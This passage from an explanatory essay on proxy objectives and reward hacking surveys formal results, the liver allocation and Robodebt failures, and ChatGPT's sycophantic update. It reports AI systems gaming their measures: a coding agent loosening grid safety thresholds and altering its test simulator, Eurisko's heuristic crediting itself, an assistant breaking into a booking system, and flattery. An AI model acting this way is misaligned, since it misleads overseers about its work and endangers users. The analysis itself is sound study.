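- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, some unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state. The condition is plausible when the proxy leaves out something important, but it can fail. For example, if the limit were *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility were *x* + 2*y* and the proxy were *y*, each unit of resources would add twice as much utility in *y* as in *x*. The best state would then have *x* at its minimum, and maximising the proxy would lead to it.

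Minimal Balance can hold even when the system improves the world. In the happiness and beauty example, it holds for a world that starts at (2, 2), which misses the best state but still improves. Actual Balance, together with the theorem, implies that the system ends in a state worth less than the one it started in. It holds at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

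Both conditions also need less information about true utility than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better or worse than others.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. It states that losing a certain feature entirely would be worse than the present, and the theorem adds only that the system will lose it. But this makes the condition practical to check in a real system. Neth considers an academic department that maximises its number of publications. If publishing only insignificant papers would leave its research worse than it is now, however many it published, maximising the count will make its research worse. Actual Balance probably does not hold for a route planner that minimises travel time and ignores scenery, because most commuters would accept the dullest possible road if it saved them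 enough time.

### On the way to the end state

All these results concern the state that the system eventually reaches. They do not show how long it takes to get there or what happens on the way, and Neth points out that working this out requires further assumptions about how the system searches. True utility may rise for years before it falls, or fall from the first step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in the worst case, a system gives up a great deal of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and does harm as soon as it is switched on. They also prove that any improvement in the proxy improves true utility when three conditions hold. First, the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up unmentioned features only as far as its gains in the proxy require. Second, the proxy includes the features on which extra resources currently do the most good, and values them as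 true utility does. Third, the world stays within a certain distance of its starting state, and that distance depends on the case.

A well-chosen proxy can therefore be useful for modest changes. A company is probably safe moving a little attention from its worst-performing feature to its most valued one, but it has no such assurance if it reorganises everything around a single number. Real systems may also never reach the end state, because they can't control some features or because someone stops them. Neth discusses remedies such as changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse, but these require somebody to notice that true utility is falling.

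### Proxies that can never mislead

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy goes wrong by leaving features out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider proxies of any kind, and ask whether raising the proxy could ever lower the true reward, their counterpart of true utility. They compare policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

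*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never reduces the true reward, although the true reward may stay the same.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because when one outcome scores higher than another, it leads by at least one room, and the kitchen can at most cancel that lead. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. In this house, leaving rooms out of the proxy is harmless if together they are worth no more than any single room it includes.

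However, the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only if a coin lands heads, averages 0.5 both on the proxy and in value to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks these policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may choose any probabilities for its actions, any unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. The result also holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

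They also prove that for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without being constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the proof, which requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line. The paper also extends the analysis to systems that have the right reward but wrong beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. These systems can rank policies in the wrong order too, and limiting them to a finite set of policies does not guarantee a useful exception.

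These results set a very high standard, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including policies that no system would ever find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a low proxy score and a high true reward, which makes the proxy hackable but is no reason to distrust the robot. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

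### Proxies that only correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too restrictive to describe the proxies that people use. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour. Their definitions therefore start from a base policy, such as typical human driving:

- A proxy is *r*-correlated with respect to a base policy if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, with *r* > 0, over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
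- Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

This differs from Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough. It is closer to Neth's actual proxy loss, with the base policy as the starting point.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate the traffic around them. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well when the cars drive as people do. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes the cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

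Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five test settings. Higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Setting | True reward of base policy | True reward after maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 |
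| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the chatbot setting, the researchers used a larger and more robust model of human preferences as a substitute for the true reward. They chose settings that others had already used to study reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits known cases, but they don't show how common such cases are.

Even a very strong correlation between a proxy and true quality can break down. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, such as a chatbot's answers to a question. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant score, perhaps for sounding confident. Suppose the chatbot normally gives the answers in the following proportions.

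| Answer | Share of normal answers | True quality | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 1% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and quality is then about 0.94, and the average quality is 0.75. But C has the highest proxy score, so a system that maximises the proxy always gives C, the worst answer. C is so rare in normal use that it hardly affects the correlation.

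Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad this can get. It compares a new policy with the base policy and measures each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is zero if they behave identically and very large if the new policy often does things that were rare before. For a chatbot that always gives one answer, χ² is 1 divided by that answer's share of the base policy's answers, minus 1. That makes it 1 for answer A and 99 for answer C. In the original units of quality, the formula guarantees that always giving A gains at least 0.10, and the actual gain is 0.15. For C, it guarantees only a loss of at most 0.36, and the actual loss is 0.35.

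A designer who relies on a correlation should check how common the favoured behaviour was in the data where the correlation was found. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face in use. It also notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real target.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

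An outcome worse than the starting point is not necessarily a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when it becomes one. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how a system brings them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Their result does not cover objectives that score the actions themselves, such as imitating what a person would do.

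One of their examples is a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its reward rises, but so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw these tricks could rule them out, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

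One way to define a catastrophe is to compare two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy reflects no knowledge of the world or of what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there. An uninformed objective has nothing to do with what the designer wants, but a capable system pursues it with full knowledge of the world and might rearrange the world in ways that people would find terrible. A result counts as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold set between these two baselines.

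The model assumes that random behaviour is safe, because doing great harm takes competence. For example, an agent that made random edits to the grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted. This assumption fits a robot lying on the floor better than a system that already directly controls dangerous machinery.

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that the objective must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

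bits required ≥ *D*/*a*

A capable agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. The attainability *a* is this chance for the outcome where it is highest. *D* grows as good outcomes become rarer. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the expected value of pursuing an uninformed objective plus half a standard deviation.

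Dividing by *a* accounts for the designer having to rank outcomes before knowing which are possible. The agent in effect goes down the ranking and brings about the first outcome it can. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent passes about a million entries on average, so the top million or so must be mostly safe.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a second probability of 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, which would fit in a half-megabyte file. But if the information came from people choosing between pairs of outcomes, the designer would need at least 4 million choices, because each choice conveys at most one bit.

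Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of them. The terabyte figure is plausible only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. *D* depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long a full description of it would be.

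The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of the others. An agent that learned that steady power at noon is good would then learn nothing about steady power at one minute past. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, where the requirement depends on the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could almost always find some way to keep the lights on without hurting anyone, so *a* for that group would be close to 1, and the requirement would shrink to a few bits.

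The result also requires that what the designer values be independent of which outcomes are possible, that the designer fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment and never correct it later, and that the agent find the policy that maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that the result can change when the agent optimises less strongly. No matter how little information the designer can supply, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than any uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

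Many current AI systems do not meet these conditions, because developers stop training early and deploy a model that no longer explicitly maximises its training reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model might still behave as if it were maximising that reward.

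## How the gap arises in rule-based systems

Few rule-based systems search as hard for a high score as the agents in these formal models. Many only apply a formula or a threshold. They usually fail as the bank's fraud rule did, by exactly following instructions that left something out.

That rule, which blocks card payments abroad above 5,000 euros, could contain four mistakes of this kind:

- An omitted consideration: the bank wants to lose less money to fraud, and gives no weight to what a blocked payment costs a traveller.
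- A wrong time horizon or threshold: the size of a payment does matter, but 5,000 euros is too low where ordinary hotel bills exceed it.
- A missing exception: the rule suits most customers, but not those who told the bank about their trip.
- A rule that can act on its own score: the bank judges its software by the number of fraud cases in a log, and the software can edit the log.

One system can have several of these faults, and the hand-set weights in social media feeds can have all of them. Designers usually fix an omitted consideration by adding a term to the objective, a wrong time horizon by changing a number, and a missing exception by adding a condition. If a rule can change its own score, they usually put a barrier between the rule and the record of that score.

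### An omitted consideration: Boston's school start times

School buses cost less when schools start at different times. If two schools have two bus routes each, they need four buses when they start together but only two when one starts an hour later, because each bus can make a second trip. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* explains that Boston's school district staggers its start times for this reason. Some schools therefore have to start early, and a change at one school affects others.

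Researchers at MIT built the district an optimisation program that chooses school start times and bus routes together. The district wanted later starts for teenagers, no late finishes for young children, and lower transport costs. In December 2017 it published a timetable that served these goals well but would have changed the start times of most of the city's schools. Some primary schools would have started at 7:15 and sent children home early in the afternoon. Parents had arranged jobs and childcare around the old times. They protested, and the district dropped the plan the same month.

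The goals had left out how much families valued their existing school start times. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this was an unmentioned feature, and the program sacrificed it wherever doing so saved a bus or let teenagers start later. The mathematics did not require the omission, since the method can handle any number of community objectives alongside transport costs, according to *From School Buses to Start Times*, which describes the program.

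Another district, the research partner in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018), did include this consideration. It preferred schedules that stayed close to current start times, and wanted to spread any changes fairly. Suppose one plan moves a single school by 90 minutes, and another moves three schools by 30 minutes each. The total change is the same, but a district that minimises the largest change will choose the second plan. Limiting changes in this way makes it harder to correct any unfairness in the existing timetable, and harder to give teenagers later starts, which *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* links to better behaviour and school results.

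Boston kept the part of the program that plans bus routes. It took 50 buses off the road and saved almost $5 million, and INFORMS reports that the district used it for at least two consecutive years. New routes don't change school hours, so the goal of minimising cost probably left out much less of what families cared about.

### A wrong horizon: the UK liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national formula for deciding which adult patient is offered a donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: to gain more years of life from transplanted livers, and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, summarise the formula, called the Transplant Benefit Score:

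score = predicted survival with the transplant − predicted survival without it

The predictions use 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The weights come from survival statistics, but people chose the formula, and it stays the same until they change it.

NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference between two predictions of five-year survival, so the score ignores any life beyond five years.

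| | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 4 years | 34 years | 30 years | 1 year |
| Patient aged 65 | 1 year | 13 years | 12 years | 4 years |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years of life, but the older patient gets the liver.

Calculations based on 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit show the same pattern. The median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for patients aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, it was 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 days for the younger. The older group's median score was therefore almost twice the younger group's, although the two groups were about equally ill by standard measures.

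The cap also changed what the score measured. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is therefore about 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. The score mostly measures who would die soonest without a new liver.

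This serves the aim of reducing deaths on the waiting list better than the aim of gaining years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme 42 month monitoring report* compared the 39 months before and after the change. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list fell from 6% to 4%. Death rates fell in every age group except 26 to 39, and for every type of patient except those with liver cancer.

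A separate fault disadvantaged cancer patients. When Attia and colleagues added a small cancer to simulated patients, the patients' predicted survival without a transplant roughly doubled, which made an offer less likely. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happens because the score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were also 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. New estimates took effect in October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*, and Narayanan and colleagues say this revision corrected the bias against cancer patients.

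It is less clear how far a longer horizon would favour the young. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without a transplant over a longer period. The gain in survival was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for ages 30 to 49, 6.3 for ages 50 to 69, and 3.7 for ages 70 or more. These figures also have a time limit, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Based on these figures, a longer horizon would probably remove much of the advantage of patients in their sixties without putting the youngest adults first.

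In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, asked it to look beyond five years and count quality of life on the waiting list, which the score also omits. One patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." By September a draft of the review recommended that the score should no longer use unadjusted age and should include quality of life, and that patients should be able to appeal. PSC Support's *NLOS* welcomed all three changes. At the end of the year Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the scheme's critics in 2023, would help lead the implementation.

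### A missing exception: Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for past overpayments. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their earnings for the whole year. For many people, it spread the year's earnings evenly over the year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the government then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported.

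The method works for someone whose earnings never change. A simplified example shows how it fails for others. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, and for the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

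| While she is on the benefit | Using actual earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Deduction per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

She received A$6,500, so the averaged calculation gives her a debt of A$5,850, but she owes nothing. If she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and reported it, the two columns would be identical and there would be no debt.

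The rule needed an exception for people with uneven earnings, who were more than a small minority. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who prepared a report for the official inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for many people without standard full-time hours. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't match. Adding an exception to a rule is not enough when the exception covers so many people. The government needed evidence of each person's earnings in each fortnight.

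The scheme ran until November 2019. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It later refunded what people had paid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. In his statement on the day it reported, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

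SBS News reported that the commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone. Some victims continued to seek compensation in court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle their class action.

### A rule that can act on its own score: Eurisko

Douglas Lenat developed the program Eurisko at Stanford University from 1976. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". Lenat and his colleagues wrote the first ones, and the program could make new ones by applying heuristics to other heuristics. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* reports that each concept and heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred heuristics of higher worth.

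The program also recorded who or what had created each concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, these entries all named Lenat at first, but the names of heuristics gradually replaced his as the program created its own concepts.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. The researchers were excited but could not see what it did so well. They monitored it closely and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. A heuristic's worth was supposed to measure its useful discoveries, but it depended on a record that H59 could change. This harmed only the researchers, by misleading them about which heuristics were useful.

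This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have altered any ordinary safeguard. Lenat finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. Another strange heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Lenat did not have to fix this one, because it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

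Eurisko is close to a learned system because the program itself produced H59, but every part of it was explicit code. That code has since turned up in public archives, according to the forum post *Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO*, so others can now examine it.

### Are rules safer because people can read them?

Reading an explicit rule does not always reveal its fault, and the people who find a fault often cannot correct it. Many people still consider explicit rules safer than learned models because anyone can read and repair them, and being able to read a rule is a real advantage. Narayanan and colleagues note that automation forced transplant officials to state their criteria, and that people can debate the merits of a precisely stated policy, which is harder to do with a doctor's private judgement.

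Sometimes people can spot the gap just by reading what a system is designed to predict. In 2015, three years before the liver scheme began, a patient group told officials that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The group only had to know what the score would predict, not any of the weights. Public information about the scheme discussed the 28 inputs prominently, but Narayanan and colleagues argue that the predicted quantity often matters more for fairness than the inputs do.

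The fault in the cancer score was harder to see. People can inspect the weights in the score's regression models one by one, but the fault appeared only when the results of two separate models were compared for the same patient. Attia and colleagues found it by simulating patients. Lenat's team had all of Eurisko's code but still had to watch H59 at work before they understood it. In Boston, the parents looked up their own school in the timetable rather than studying the optimisation program.

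People affected by a rule may find it more useful to try it on a particular case than to read it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old liver patient, asked the health service how the score worked, and staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned how it treated younger people from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. The 2025 draft review recommended an official tool of this kind.

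Meredith knew about the fault, but she could not appeal against the score and her doctors could not override it. The patient group's warning in 2015 had not changed the cap. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available, but that does not explain why the cap remained for so long. In September 2025, PSC Support complained that some agreed adjustments had been waiting for more than five years, and called for computer systems that could be changed quickly.

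Some patients received livers without going through the score, because it did not control every liver. When a donor has died after the heart stopped, rather than from brain death, the transplant centre chooses the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members, since it lets doctors make up for the score's disadvantages. One doctor claimed that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that, in three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 had received them by other routes. These figures refute the doctor's claim, but without equivalent figures for older patients they do not show that the score treated younger patients fairly.

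Robodebt is the strongest counterexample to the argument from readability. Its central rule fits in one sentence, and a few lines of arithmetic show the rule's fault. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought, "they can't possibly have done that". The scheme continued for two more years. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" when used without other evidence. She also found it remarkable how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality.

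The fault probably survived partly because its errors appeared to favour the government. Robodebt had been introduced as a budget measure, and a false debt looked like recovered money, so the government, unlike the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, had little reason to look for the mistake. The people who received the debts also had to contest them one at a time, sometimes for periods as far back as 2010. The full facts emerged only after a royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

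Boston's families were in a much stronger position because they all saw the result at once, months before it would take effect, and could put pressure on the city together. Explicit rules seem safer under those conditions. But being able to read a rule gives the people it affects little protection when they cannot test it in advance and nobody independent of the operator can order a change.

A repair may also fail to last when a system is searching for gaps in the rules. Eurisko showed this in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under several hundred pages of rules. One rule said that a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough crew. Its fleet won the national tournament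 in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, which made most of the fleet's unusual features useless. Eurisko found new loopholes and won again in 1982. Lenat thought that any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to be incomplete.

Fixing a rule-based system carefully can take years, as it did with kidney allocation in the United States. According to Stanford HAI, the old rules sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient with a short life expectancy, and sometimes gave an old kidney to a young patient who would later need another. The organisation in charge began rewriting the rules in 2003 and held several public debates. A 2008 proposal would have maximised years of life by favouring younger patients across the board, the opposite of what the British liver score did. Participants also had to consider fairness between ages and races. Narayanan and colleagues credit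 the public's involvement with uncovering flaws that the developers had not foreseen. But the old rules, which they consider far worse than the new ones, stayed in force for the decade the process took.

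## How the gap arises in learned systems

Nobody writes the decision rules of a learned system, so critics can't check them for a missing exception, as they could with Robodebt's averaging. But people still choose what the system learns to predict, or what feedback counts as reward, and either choice can fail to capture what users want. Even a good choice can lead to the wrong behaviour, because different behaviours may score equally well on the training cases. With a chatbot or a coding agent (a program that writes and edits software by itself), each request adds another imperfect objective, because users leave much of what they want unsaid.

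### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to predict who needs one most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a leading example. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the software's inputs, the quantity it predicted, its scores and the patients' later health.

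The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient's risk from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital's programme automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect of this difference, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

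The cause was the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The software's makers wanted to find patients with great health needs, and they chose total medical spending in the coming year as the label. Insurers record spending precisely, and sicker people cost more on average. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including mistrust of the health system, discrimination within it, and poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for insured people.

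The score was fair as a prediction of spending. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A model that predicted spending more accurately would therefore have kept the bias, just as better click predictions bring back the worse article in the reading app.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's records, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

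| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while that group's share of all costs fell by about a quarter.

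The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with costs and left the rest of the training unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' choices only slightly increased the share of Black patients in the hospital's programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

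Spending was a reasonable choice of label. One purpose of these programmes is to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. The new label made the target much better, but it was still inexact. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may understate illness among people who struggle to see a doctor. Even a perfect measure of need would not show who would benefit most from the programme, which a health system has to know to use its places well.

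### Learning a reward from people's judgements

Hospital records at least contain something to predict. No record contains the right answer to a request for advice, so developers of chatbots use people's judgements. In the usual method, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits these choices:

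probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. The chatbot then writes far more replies than people could ever judge themselves, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

The reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those that people compared. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a hypothetical example in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). Raters like a few emojis, so training favours emojis, and the chatbot ends up putting them in everything.

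| Emojis in a reply | Value to readers | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | −6 | 6 |

Suppose raters only ever compared replies with two emojis or fewer. A score of one point per emoji fits their choices fairly well. Readers benefit as training raises the score from 0 to 2 but lose as it rises further, and the score does not show where the harm begins. Researchers call this overoptimisation of the reward model. It is a case of proxy failure, like the earlier example of the rare answer C.

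More comparisons can fix this fault if they include replies full of emojis, but they cannot fix faults in the judgements themselves. In another of Dragan's examples, someone asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. A reward model that predicted this user's ratings perfectly would reward the break-in.

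Dragan also describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere, who used tasks where they knew the true reward. After the model was trained on human feedback, its results looked better to human evaluators but were worse, apparently because the training had made its work harder to evaluate.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the update reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

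OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, is safe, pleases users, and fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

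Changes that pass testing separately can fail when combined. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9 respectively. Two planned changes would each move 15 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to user feedback.

| Weights (primary : feedback) | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80 : 20, before the changes | 7.4 | 5.8 |
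| 65 : 35, after either change alone | 6.95 | 6.4 |
| 50 : 50, after both | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The frank reply stays ahead after either change, but it falls behind after both.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the weakness of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

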